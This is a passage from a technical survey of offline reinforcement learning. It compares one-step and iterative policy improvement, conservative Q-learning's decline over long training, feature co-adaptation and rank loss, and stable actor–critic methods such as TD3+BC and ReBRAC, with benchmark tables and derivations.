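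| Walker2d-random | 6.1 ± 0.3 | 5.0 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper-random | 7.8 ± 0.3 | 15.4 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 0.1 |

The strongest evidence for stopping after one improvement step comes from Hopper-medium, where the one-step score is about 29 points above the iterative one and the standard errors are tiny by comparison. Plain behavior cloning scores 49.8 there, so the iterative version gained only three to four points over cloning, while a single step gained more than 33. The HalfCheetah-medium result is less certain, because the iterative scores vary so much between seeds that their 15-point deficit is less than two standard errors. On HalfCheetah-random, the iterative version scores more than twice as high as the one-step version.

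Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared their one-step methods with the best scores that Fu and colleagues had published for iterative algorithms. The best of the three one-step methods scored higher on 10 of 16 datasets and tied on one. Its largest leads were on medium-replay data, where it scored 71.6 against 26.7 on Walker2d and 94.1 against 48.6 on Hopper. It fell furthest behind on HalfCheetah-random, where it scored 6.9 against 35.4.

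This second comparison is less reliable than the first. Cloning scores 70.2 on Walker2d-medium in the new experiments but 6.6 in the older results that Goo and Niekum reprint, probably because the new experiments used later releases of the datasets. Two of the supposedly iterative scores, 111.9 on Hopper-medium-expert and 56.9 on a task with a simulated hand and a pen, are identical to cloning's scores in those older results.

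The controlled comparison is weak in a different way, because its iterative version is basic. It has no second critic or ensemble, and without early stopping, the score of a run that peaks and then declines does not reflect the peak. On HalfCheetah-random, the iterative version reaches less than half of the best published iterative score. The table is therefore good evidence that repeated improvement steps hurt this algorithm, but weaker evidence about iterative methods with better safeguards.

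A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), compares methods on OGBench as well as D4RL and still lists ReBRAC, a behaviour-regularised actor–critic, as competitive. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) reports that a chain of small policy steps can beat a single step on the D4RL locomotion tasks.

### Why the repeated versions crash

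On HalfCheetah-medium, the iterative version's learning curves rise and then crash unless the penalty is strong, and with a strong penalty all three versions perform about equally. A policy that stays very close to β has nearly the same action values as β, so re-evaluating it adds little. The one-step version works across a much wider range of α, and its best α is usually lower, so it can safely move further from the data using a single critic.

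This difference in sensitivity matters because the researchers chose α in the simulator. With six values and three seeds, they tested 18 trained policies for each method and dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues defend this as realistic for robotics, where engineers can try a few policies on the real machine. It would not be realistic for medical treatment. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who showed that an algorithm's measured performance changes with the number of such online tests. Online tuning probably helps the iterative version most, since a bad α hurts its performance most. Without a simulator, the one-step advantage could be larger than it is in the table.

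The independent critics from the previous section, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained on fresh data, help explain the crash. Across 90 saved policies, their squared error generally increased with the policy's KL divergence from β, but only the critic used in training tended to overestimate.

Mean squared error doesn't distinguish noisy value estimates from consistently high ones. A critic that is 10 too high on half the state–action pairs and 10 too low on the other half has a mean squared error of 100. So does a critic that is 10 too high everywhere, but its average error is +10 rather than zero. Distribution shift makes estimates noisier, so it should produce errors in both directions. Consistent overestimation requires a link between the critic's errors and the choice of policy. The training critic has this link because the actor was updated throughout the run to favor actions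 that this critic valued highly. The independent critic played no part in choosing the policy, so it is as likely to underestimate the policy's value as to overestimate it.

The control also suggests that ordinary over-fitting isn't the whole explanation. The independent critics learned from a dataset of about the same size and could over-fit it just as badly, yet they didn't overestimate. The researchers also measured the errors at recorded state–action pairs, where the critic has a real reward and a real next state to learn from. Large overestimates at those pairs most likely came from the actor's choice of next actions in the bootstrapped targets. All of this evidence comes from one dataset and one update rule, so it shows that the mechanism occurs but not how common it is.

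### When more steps help

To follow up on the reversal on random data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues built HalfCheetah datasets of equal size in which 0, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the trajectories came from the medium policy and the rest from the random one. The iterative version did better on purely random data, but the one-step version did better once even a small share of the trajectories came from the medium policy.

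Their advice follows the same pattern. Repeated improvement can help when the dataset is large and covers the states and actions well. One step is often better when the behaviour policy is already fairly good and therefore covers less. They say they have no precise rule for the boundary between these cases. The mixing experiment can't establish one either, because each added medium trajectory both improves the average behaviour and reduces the share of random exploration. Their two gridworlds also confound behaviour quality with coverage.

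### Discrete actions

In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) tested the one-step idea on video games. Their method, behaviour value estimation (BVE), trains a SARSA critic on the recorded actions. At deployment, the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. This needs no actor because there are only a few possible actions to compare, and the only improvement step happens after training.

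With the full Atari data, BVE scored about the same as double DQN, a deep form of double Q-learning. On smaller subsets, BVE did considerably better, and double DQN severely overestimated values. Both methods bootstrap from one time step to the next. They differ mainly in that double DQN's target uses the action that the current critic ranks highest, while BVE's uses the action recorded in the data. Bootstrapping over time therefore can't have caused the severe overestimation alone. The target also had to follow the changing policy. However, a critic that avoided bootstrapping altogether by learning directly from the observed returns performed poorly on Atari.

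On the full data, a ranking penalty mattered far more than the number of improvement steps. The penalty pushes down the values of unrecorded actions until they are below the recorded action's value by a fixed margin, with more weight on states from successful episodes. On 37 games not used for tuning, BVE with this penalty reached a median normalised score of 109.1, Q-learning with the same penalty reached 108.2, and double DQN without it reached 83.1.

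A single improvement step can still fail, as it did in DeepMind Lab, a set of partially observed 3D environments. On expert data from a task about collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, cloning scored 28.0, while BVE scored only 4.4 and R2D2, a Q-learning method, scored 4.7. An expert tries few alternatives, so the critic has little data for estimating the values of most actions, and even one greedy step at deployment can select an action whose value is poorly estimated. Adding the ranking penalty raised BVE's score to 17.1. When the expert's data included 25% random actions, BVE with the penalty scored 25.6, ahead of cloning at 17.5.

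Gulcehre and colleagues also prove that one step is sometimes all that anyone needs. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, every attempt ends, there is no discounting, and the only reward comes at the end and is either low (L) or high (H). Suppose also that β has some chance of reaching H from every state where H is still possible. The value of an action under β is then

$$Q^{\beta}(s,a)=L+(H-L)\,p(s,a)$$

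where p(s,a) is the probability that β goes on to reach H after taking a. From a state where H is still possible, the greedy policy picks the action with the highest p, which is above zero. The next state must then be one from which H is still possible. The same argument applies there, and because every attempt ends, the policy eventually reaches H. The cube-and-drawer task from the first section would qualify if its physics were deterministic, each attempt had a time limit and γ were 1. The operators could be clumsy as long as they sometimes succeeded.

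This property is common in benchmark games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari, Procgen and MiniGrid, some with tens of millions of states. In 104 of them, a policy that acts greedily on the values of uniformly random behaviour is optimal, so a second round of improvement would not improve the policy further.

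Both results assume exact values. If random play reaches the goal once in ten thousand attempts, the values of good and bad actions differ very little, and a critic trained on a limited dataset may rank them wrongly. This may explain why one step can be optimal in principle on random data but score badly in practice. The proof also doesn't cover HalfCheetah-random, which has continuous actions and gives a reward at every step.

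### One evaluation still needs a restraint

Goo and Niekum reached a similar position on D4RL with a more elaborate method, *You Only Evaluate Once* (YOEO). It first learns the distribution of β's returns from each state, then fits Q(s,a) to the recorded reward plus the discounted median return from the next state. A penalty lowers the values of sampled actions when they exceed a chosen percentile of β's returns from that state. The threshold is the 10th percentile for uniformly random actions and the 90th for actions from an actor that searches for overvalued choices.

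YOEO is a borderline case of decoupling. Replacing its actor with random noise would change the final critic, because the actor determines which actions' values the penalty lowers. But the actor does not affect the return distribution, which supplies all the targets, so a value that the actor has exploited cannot spread to earlier states.

On 23 datasets with three seeds each, YOEO mostly performed about as well as iterative methods. It scored 63.2 on one kitchen task where the best earlier method had 43.8, but only 4.5 on HalfCheetah-random, where the best had 35.4. Its performance depended heavily on its safeguards. On Hopper-medium it scored 71.9 with the penalty and five critics, 54.6 with the penalty and one critic, and 2.7 with five critics and no penalty, because the unpenalised critic gave nearly the same value to different actions. The one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues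 scored 83.3 on a later release of this dataset with no penalty on the critic, but it did constrain the actor. Evaluating only once keeps errors from compounding across rounds, but some safeguard must still stop the single improvement step from choosing actions whose values the critic has extrapolated.

Goo and Niekum also tested the effect of iteration more directly. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an iterative method whose critic loss includes a penalty that lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded ones. They kept this penalty but changed the critic's target to use the recorded next action, so that the critic evaluated only β. Over six datasets, the change made no consistent difference. The three Hopper scores moved by less than three points. On Walker2d, the altered version scored higher on medium-replay data (26.7 against 13.3) and medium-expert data (83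 against 63), but lower on medium data (65 against 78.8). With three seeds per dataset, there is no sign in these results that CQL gained much from repeated improvement. Goo and Niekum suspected that CQL's penalty was so strong that the critic ended up close to β's values anyway.

### When many steps equal one

Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact version of this suspicion for a method that resembles CQL. Its critic learns with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and its actor maximises log Q. When the penalty has a coefficient of exactly 1, each critic update has the solution

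$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\frac{\beta(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

The penalty therefore scales down the value of any action that π takes more often than β. Now define Q̃ = Q·π/β, which removes the scaling. Inside the expectation, each next action has probability π(a′|s′) and value Q̃·β/π. The two factors of π cancel, which leaves an average over β:

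$$\tilde Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\beta}\big[\tilde Q(s',a')\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the behaviour policy, so Q̃ converges to Q^β for any π. The actor then maximises log Q = log Q^β + log β − log π. Averaged over the policy's actions, this is log Q^β minus a reverse-KL penalty, which is a one-step objective. The penalty cancels the policy's influence on everything except the final scaling, even though the method appears to evaluate a new policy at every round.

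The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, positive rewards, exact targets, a policy that only uses actions β might take, and training that reaches equilibrium. CQL uses a squared error and penalises Q instead of log Q. The result also extends to coefficients below 1, but the matching "one-step" method then draws its next actions from a mixture of π and β. Its targets therefore depend on the learned policy, so the match with a truly decoupled method holds only when the coefficient is 1.

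The prediction partly holds for CQL. Eysenbach and colleagues generated 100 small gridworlds and looked at the states where CQL chose a suboptimal action. On the vast majority of gridworlds, CQL's agreement with a one-step method in those states was well above the 20% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest at a moderate penalty, since a very strong penalty pushed CQL towards the random behaviour policy.

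They also compared value estimates with real returns on four D4RL datasets. The one-step critic underestimated the learned policy's return on all four, which is expected when the critic estimates the value of β and the learned policy is better than β. CQL's critic overestimated on two of the four, although a strong enough penalty provably gives underestimates. Low estimates show that overestimation hasn't built up, but not that the critic ranks actions correctly.

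The equivalence concerns only the solutions the two methods reach when every value is exact. It ignores approximation error, which repeated improvement exploits, and does not establish how many updates either method needs. The two methods can therefore behave very differently during a long training run.

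## Conservative Q-learning runs that get worse with more training

A one-step method prevents iterative error exploitation by training the critic independently of the learned policy. In Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the learned policy still affects the critic's training, but CQL lowers the values of actions that the data don't support, which leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit. CQL critics tend to give low estimates, yet several long CQL runs lost much of the return they had reached earlier. Runaway overestimation therefore can't be the only cause of performance collapse.

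### A penalty on unsupported actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty with weight α to the usual bootstrapped loss:

$$\min_{Q}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\bar Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the values of the actions the critic currently rates highest. The term after it raises the values of recorded actions. These effects largely cancel for actions that are both highly rated and common in the data. CQL is an interleaved method because the next action a′ still comes from the current actor or, when actions are discrete, from the maximum over Q.

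With a table in place of the network, each update has a simple form. Let μ be the distribution of actions that the penalty pushes down, which is close to the current policy:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_k(s',a')\big]-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

In the two-state example from the section on repeated improvement, β takes the overvalued action d 5% of the time, and the first improvement step raises this to 28%. If μ equals the new policy, the penalty lowers the value of d by 4.6α and raises the value of c by 0.24α, so an α of about 0.21 would cancel d's false lead of 1. The penalty also grows as the policy takes d more often, which opposes the drift that iterative error exploitation depends on.

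These adjustments average to zero over β's actions and, when μ equals the policy, to zero or less over the policy's actions. Kumar and colleagues use this to prove that the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value, provided that α is large enough to cover sampling error and the policy changes slowly. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action such as c can still be too high.

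"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that CQL underestimated the policy's value, as its theory predicts. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 below the policy's actual discounted return, while taking the smaller of two ordinary critics' values gave estimates that were millions too high. On Hopper-expert, the return of BEAR, which constrains the policy but not the critic, fell with extra training, while CQL's return did not fall over the same number of steps. The paper used a million training steps for all its D4RL policies and listed a simple early-stopping rule as an open problem.

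### What longer runs did

In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) trained CQL on AntMaze for 2 and 3 million steps at three times the usual learning rate. They count these runs as six and nine times the default amount of training. They repeated the runs with an added regulariser, also called DR3. The table gives mean scores over three seeds for these runs. The scores at 1 million steps come from the original CQL experiments, which used an automatically tuned α or, on some mazes, a fixed α of 5.

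| Maze | CQL, 1M, tuned α | CQL, 1M, α = 5 | CQL, 2M | CQL, 3M | CQL + DR3, 2M | CQL + DR3, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 74.0 | – | 84.0 | 87.0 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| umaze-diverse | 84.0 | – | 45.7 | 36.3 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| medium-play | 61.2 | – | 24.0 | 16.0 | 73.0 | 71.3 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 21 | 32.7 | 48.3 | 67.0 | 61.7 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

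The table is weak evidence that CQL decays with more training, even though its scores on the large mazes drop sharply from left to right. The longer runs used a fixed α of 5, and with that setting CQL already scored only 2 and 5 on the large mazes after a million steps. The dataset releases and learning rates also differed. Within the longer runs, CQL's average over the six mazes barely changed, from 31.8 at 2 million steps to 31.3 at 3 million. The table is much better evidence that DR3 helps, since the average with DR3 was 54.9 at 3 million steps.

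Learning curves are stronger evidence of decay. When CQL was trained on a random 20% of an online agent's experience, its return on Walker2d and Ant (the AntMaze robot) collapsed within about 1 to 1.5 million steps, and its return on Hopper oscillated. Kumar and colleagues tried five values of the penalty weight α between 1 and 20, and the collapse looked the same with all of them, so a poor choice of α is an unlikely cause. With DR3, CQL maintained its performance over 4 million steps. In another test, they started CQL from a critic that already performed well on the Atari game Asterix. The score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 without DR3 and to about 4,300 with it.

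CQL's performance doesn't always decline with more training. Across 17 Atari games, CQL trained on 5% of an online agent's data finished with a normalised score of 89.6, above its average of 78.1 during training. REM, a Q-learning method that trains on random mixtures of many value estimates, averaged 25.9 and finished at 3.9. Adding DR3 raised REM's final score to 74.8.

DR3 doesn't fully solve the problem either. On Atari, runs with DR3 still declined from their peaks, though by less than runs without it. Adding DR3 to BRAC, a behaviour-regularised actor–critic, raised the final score from 2.1 to 71.5 on HalfCheetah-expert but lowered it from 24.8 to 6.7 on HalfCheetah-medium-expert.

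### Features that become too similar

A neural critic learns features φ(s,a), the outputs of its last hidden layer, and computes the Q-value as a weighted sum of them, wᵀφ(s,a). DR3 targets what Kumar and colleagues call feature co-adaptation, in which the dot product φ(s,a)ᵀφ(s′,a′) between the feature vectors of consecutive state–action pairs keeps growing during training. The dot product can grow because the two vectors become more alike or because they become larger in magnitude.

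Large dot products between the features of consecutive state-action pairs can prevent bootstrapped training from converging. If a critic has a single feature, equal to 1 for the current pair and f for the next, increasing its weight w by 0.1 raises the current estimate by 0.1 and its target by 0.1γf. With γ = 0.99, the target moves further than the estimate whenever f exceeds about 1.01, so training can never close the gap. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that training a critic with fixed features fails to converge if the dot products, summed over the dataset, are at least 1/γ times the sum of the squared feature lengths.

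To explain why training would favour such features, they start from the fact that a large network can fit the same targets with many different weights. Random noise in gradient descent moves the network among these solutions. Under a simple assumption about the noise, their analysis implies that training settles where the following quantity is low:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{i}\Big(\big\|\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i)\big\|^2-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta Q(s_i,a_i)^{\top}\nabla_\theta Q(s'_i,a'_i)\Big)$$

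Supervised learning has the squared norm too, and it favours small gradients. The dot product appears only with bootstrapping, and its minus sign favours gradients that are large and aligned. For the weights of the last layer, these gradients are just the features. DR3 counteracts the effect by adding the feature dot products to the loss with a small positive weight:

$$c_0\sum_{i}\phi(s_i,a_i)^{\top}\phi(s'_i,a'_i)$$

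The analysis also predicts a difference between recorded and unrecorded next actions. If a′ is the recorded next action, the pair (s′,a′) is normally a training example itself, so the squared-norm term keeps its features small. No such term limits the features of (s′,a′) when a′ never occurs in the data for s′.

Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction with four critics trained on 1% of an online agent's data from two Atari games. The dot products stayed low for a critic that learned directly from observed returns and for a SARSA critic. They kept rising for a Q-learning critic, even though its average Q-value had settled, and for a critic that evaluated β by sampling next actions from β's distribution instead of taking them from the log.

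That last critic is the most informative because it evaluated the same fixed policy as the SARSA critic, so iterative error exploitation cannot explain the difference between them. Its next actions were absent from the log but plausible under β, so they were not out-of-distribution in the usual sense. This is evidence for in-sample value learning in particular, because a critic can be fully decoupled from the learned policy and still bootstrap from unrecorded actions.

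### Loss of rank, and targets without bootstrapping

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found a related change in the features. They put the features of many state–action pairs in a matrix and count how many of its largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. This count, the effective rank, measures how many independent directions the features use. On Atari it often ended at 20 to 100, although the network had 512 features. A network with such a low effective rank behaves like a much smaller one and can't easily give different values to states that need them.

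Rank and return usually fell together, with CQL as well as with ordinary Q-learning. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the loss of rank, which makes a simple shortage of data an unlikely cause. To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues varied both the policy and the targets:

| Policy that the critic evaluates | Training target | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps changing | Bootstrapped | Falls |
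| Keeps changing | Exact value of the current policy (gridworld only) | Does not fall significantly |
| Fixed | Bootstrapped | Falls |
| Fixed | Observed returns | Rises, then settles |

The rank fell whenever the targets were bootstrapped, whether or not the policy changed. It also fell in a gridworld when the researchers reset the network to random weights before each new set of targets, so the decline does not require damage to build up in one set of weights.

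These comparisons don't separate the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of unrecorded actions. With a fixed policy, the bootstrapped targets averaged over that policy's possible next actions, including unrecorded ones, so switching to observed returns removed both factors. The SARSA critic in the DR3 experiments bootstrapped only from recorded actions and remained stable, which suggests that the instability requires unrecorded actions. However, the DR3 experiments tracked dot products, while these comparisons tracked rank.

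Rank is also an imperfect guide to performance, and its loss looks more like a common symptom than the cause. A penalty that keeps the singular values more even improved DQN, the standard deep form of Q-learning, on all 16 Atari games tested, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1%. In the later experiments, however, REM performed badly while its rank stayed high, and DR3 improved its return while lowering its rank.

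### Stopping without a simulator

Someone who has only the recorded data can't see a policy's return fall during training. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, propose warning signs that use only quantities from training. When a CQL run produces a policy that performs badly, they call the run over-fitted if its training loss is very low and under-fitted if the loss is high.

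Their sign of over-fitting is an average Q-value, taken over the recorded state–action pairs, that first rises and then falls. An equation from their proof helps to explain the fall. Write f for this average and r̄ for the average recorded reward. Because the CQL penalty averages to zero over β's actions, one exact update in a table changes f by

$$\Delta f=\bar r-(1-\gamma)f+\gamma G$$

where G is the average gap between the highest Q-value in a state and the mean Q-value of β's actions there. G is never negative, so f can fall only if it is above β's own value, r̄/(1 − γ), and G has become small. With γ = 0.99, r̄ = 0.005 and f = 0.8, for example, f falls once G drops below about 0.003. At that point the critic rates hardly any action above β's usual ones, and a policy that maximises Q drifts back towards β. This is the opposite of the failure that CQL was meant to prevent: values fall,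 and the policy loses the improvement it had made.

A run is probably under-fitted if the average Q-value doesn't fall while the Bellman error or the CQL penalty stays large. One way to check is to train a larger model and see whether the error or penalty shrinks. In a simulated task with many kinds of objects to pick up, the Bellman error stayed between 1 and 2. Over 30 steps, this implies value errors of 30 to 60, but the values of any two policies could differ by at most 30.

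For an over-fitted run, Kumar and colleagues recommend using the latest checkpoint at the peak of the average Q-value, or the next one if the actor learns more slowly than the critic. They also suggest retraining with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, or with an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail the features can carry. For under-fitting, they suggest a larger policy network or DR3. In simulation, the rise and fall appeared mainly in the small datasets of 50 and 100 trajectories, as expected from ordinary over-fitting. Choosing checkpoints this way gave policies close to the best of each run.

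They then tried the method on real robots. A WidowX arm learned to pick up and place an object from 200 scripted attempts, of which 35% had succeeded. The average Q-value rose and fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50:

| Checkpoint | Successes in nine attempts, plain CQL | Successes in nine attempts, with information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 50 | 7 | 3 |
| Epoch 75 | 4 | 8 |
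| Epoch 100 | 4 | 7 |
| Epoch 200 | 2 | 7 |

A different arm, a Sawyer, trained with CQL failed all 12 attempts to put a lid on a pot and all 12 attempts to open a drawer. The Bellman error was large and the average Q-value did not fall, which indicated under-fitting. With a larger policy network, the arm succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer.

The Sawyer result is convincing, since a change from no successes to eight or nine would almost never happen by chance. The evidence for the stopping rule is weaker. If the WidowX policies from epochs 50 and 200 were equally good, nine attempts with each would still produce a gap as large as 7 successes against 2 about 6% of the time. The rule also works only when the average Q-value has a visible peak. In the DR3 experiments on Atari, CQL's average Q-value mostly levelled off while the feature dot products kept rising.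 If the policy gets worse during such a plateau, the rule won't detect it.

### What causes the decline

The long CQL runs don't isolate the cause of the decline. On AntMaze and the simulated robots, the actor keeps changing the targets. The Atari version of CQL has no actor, but its implicit policy still changes whenever Q does. A decline in either version could come from policy improvement, bootstrapping through time, changes inside the network, or a combination of these.

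The experiments with a fixed policy isolate changes inside the network and show that features can deteriorate without any policy improvement. They mainly measured rank and dot products, though, so they don't show how much of CQL's lost return these changes explain. DR3 provides evidence about return because it reduces the decline while still letting the policy affect the targets. But this doesn't rule out that the policy contributes to the decline, since better features might give a changing policy fewer errors to exploit.

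When CQL started from the good Asterix critic and got worse, its training loss stayed small, so the critic was still fitting its targets. Iterative error exploitation also poorly describes runs in which the average Q-value falls and the policy returns towards β, because that mechanism pushes the policy towards overvalued actions.

All four studies date from 2020 and 2021, and Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine co-authored each one. The D4RL critics in the DR3 experiments had four hidden layers of 256 units. The results therefore do not show whether much larger critics, or critics with the normalisation layers that later work uses to prevent divergence, get worse with training in the same way.

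A direct test would run CQL well past its peak in three versions, with the next action in the target taken from the current policy, a fixed clone of β, or the recorded data. If only the first version declined, the changing policy would be responsible. If the version with the clone declined too, unrecorded actions would be enough to cause the decline without any policy improvement. Goo and Niekum's altered CQL already uses the recorded action, but evidence is missing on how the return of all three versions changes over several million steps.

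## Alternating methods that stay stable, from TD3+BC on

Several interleaved methods are competitive on the standard benchmarks, so letting a policy influence its own critic does not always lead to collapse. The simplest of these methods differs from an ordinary online algorithm by little more than one term in the actor's loss.

### One extra term

TD3, the actor–critic that takes the smaller of two critics' values, fails on most offline data. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it work by adding a cloning penalty to the actor's objective. They called the result TD3+BC:

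$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\text{average of }|Q(s,a)|}$$

TD3+BC also rescales the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and makes no other changes to TD3. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a simple and strong baseline.

The critic learns exactly as in TD3. *SelfBC* (2024) writes out its target:

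$$y=r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i\big(s',\,\bar\pi(s')+\text{noise}\big)$$

Here π̄ is a delayed copy of the actor. The actor's own choice of action therefore enters the target, and TD3+BC is fully interleaved.

The penalty limits how far that choice can stray. As Choi and colleagues show, averaging the squared penalty over the data leaves the squared distance to the mean recorded action b(s), plus a constant. If the best action is inside the allowed range, setting the derivative to zero gives

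$$\pi(s)=b(s)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\nabla_a Q(s,\pi(s))$$

so the actor sits away from the mean recorded action by an amount proportional to the critic's slope. Take a single action dimension running from −1 to 1 and the default α = 2.5. If the slope is 10% of the average absolute value, the actor settles 0.125 away from the mean recorded action. If a false peak in the critic makes the slope four times steeper, the actor moves 0.5 away. The next targets then use that action, and the error spreads to earlier states as before.

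The loop is still there, but two things slow it down. The behavior cloning term always compares the actor with the data, so the actor can't drift a little further each round, as it could if the term compared it with the previous policy. And because λ has the average absolute value of Q in its denominator, the critic's influence on the actor's update doesn't increase if all its values grow tenfold.

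On 15 locomotion datasets with five seeds each, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979.3. Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method that first trains a generative model of the recorded actions, reached 974.6. CQL reached 764.3 and behavior cloning 595.3. Without the penalty, TD3 did badly everywhere except on some of the random datasets. Scores were about equal at α = 2 and α = 3 but began to drop on some tasks at α = 4, so raising α even modestly above the default can hurt performance.

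These averages hide a good deal of variation. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of a policy's ten test episodes with the mean of the ten, and the worst of the last ten evaluations in training with their mean. Both gaps were large for every offline method they tested, including TD3+BC, and small for TD3 trained online. They suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states missing from the data. A TD3+BC run can therefore avoid collapse and still end with a weak policy if training stops at a bad moment.

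### ReBRAC

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took small design choices from later methods and added them to TD3+BC. Their version, ReBRAC, has:

- three hidden layers in the actor and the critic instead of two;
- layer normalisation in the critic, which rescales the outputs of each layer to a fixed mean and spread;
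- batches of 1,024 transitions on the locomotion tasks;
- γ = 0.999 on AntMaze;
- a second cloning penalty, inside the critic's target, with its own weight κ.

The new target is

$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\bar Q(s',a')-\kappa\,(a'-\hat a')^2\Big),\qquad a'=\pi(s')$$

where â′ is the recorded next action. The critic treats each departure from the log as a cost, much like a negative reward. That works directly against the false positive rewards that drive iterative error exploitation. Tarasov and colleagues call the use of separate weights "decoupling", but the training remains interleaved in the sense of Park and colleagues.

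"Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" tuned ReBRAC, TD3+BC and IQL on four seeds and tested the chosen settings on ten new ones. The CQL scores come from earlier papers. Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated hand.

| Tasks | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (18 datasets) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
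| Adroit (12) | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC outscored IQL on all three groups. Because IQL is decoupled and had the same tuning, this is the best evidence that interleaving does not by itself make learning fail. ReBRAC also scored 102.0 on Hopper-medium, compared with 83.3 for the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. This is weaker evidence about the order of learning, because a one-step method might also gain from deeper, normalised networks. ReBRAC's results on the two large mazes still varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of about 25 points.

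The ranking changes for someone who can't test policies in a simulator, and IQL, the decoupled method, becomes the safer choice on two of the three groups of tasks. Tarasov and colleagues estimated the score to expect after trying a given number of randomly chosen settings. With one try, IQL would get 65.0 on locomotion and 53.1 on Adroit, against 62.0 and 44.1 for ReBRAC. On AntMaze, ReBRAC leads from the first try, by 67.9 to 29.8. With three tries, it leads on all three groups.

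To find out which changes mattered, they removed them one at a time, using four seeds:

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| No extra layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| No penalty on the actor | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No penalty in the critic's target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
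| One shared penalty weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |

The critic penalty and the separate weights contribute less than a point each, though they look like the main ideas. Layer normalisation accounts for almost half of the score. Yet adding only layer normalisation to TD3+BC gave 60.2, hardly more than the 58.3 that TD3+BC reached with tuning alone. Layer normalisation probably matters so much in ReBRAC because it makes the other changes safe. For example, large batches on their own cut TD3+BC's score to 7.9. ReBRAC also needs a higher discount factor on AntMaze, where restoring γ = 0.99 cut its score to 21.0, and a higher discount factor makes bootstrapping harder to stabilise.

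### A target that runs away from its estimate

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains why a normalisation layer should matter so much. The analysis starts from how one gradient step changes a network's outputs at inputs not used in that step.

Let x be a recorded state–action pair and x* the next state with the action that the policy would take there. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly the network ties two inputs together:

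$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta Q(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(x')$$

A small step that raises Q(x) in proportion to k(x,x) also changes Q(x*) in proportion to k(x*,x). Write u for the gap between the estimate and its target, Q(x) − r − γQ(x*). With step size η, one update turns the gap into

$$u_{\text{new}}=\Big(1+\eta\,\big[\gamma\,k(x^*,x)-k(x,x)\big]\Big)\,u$$

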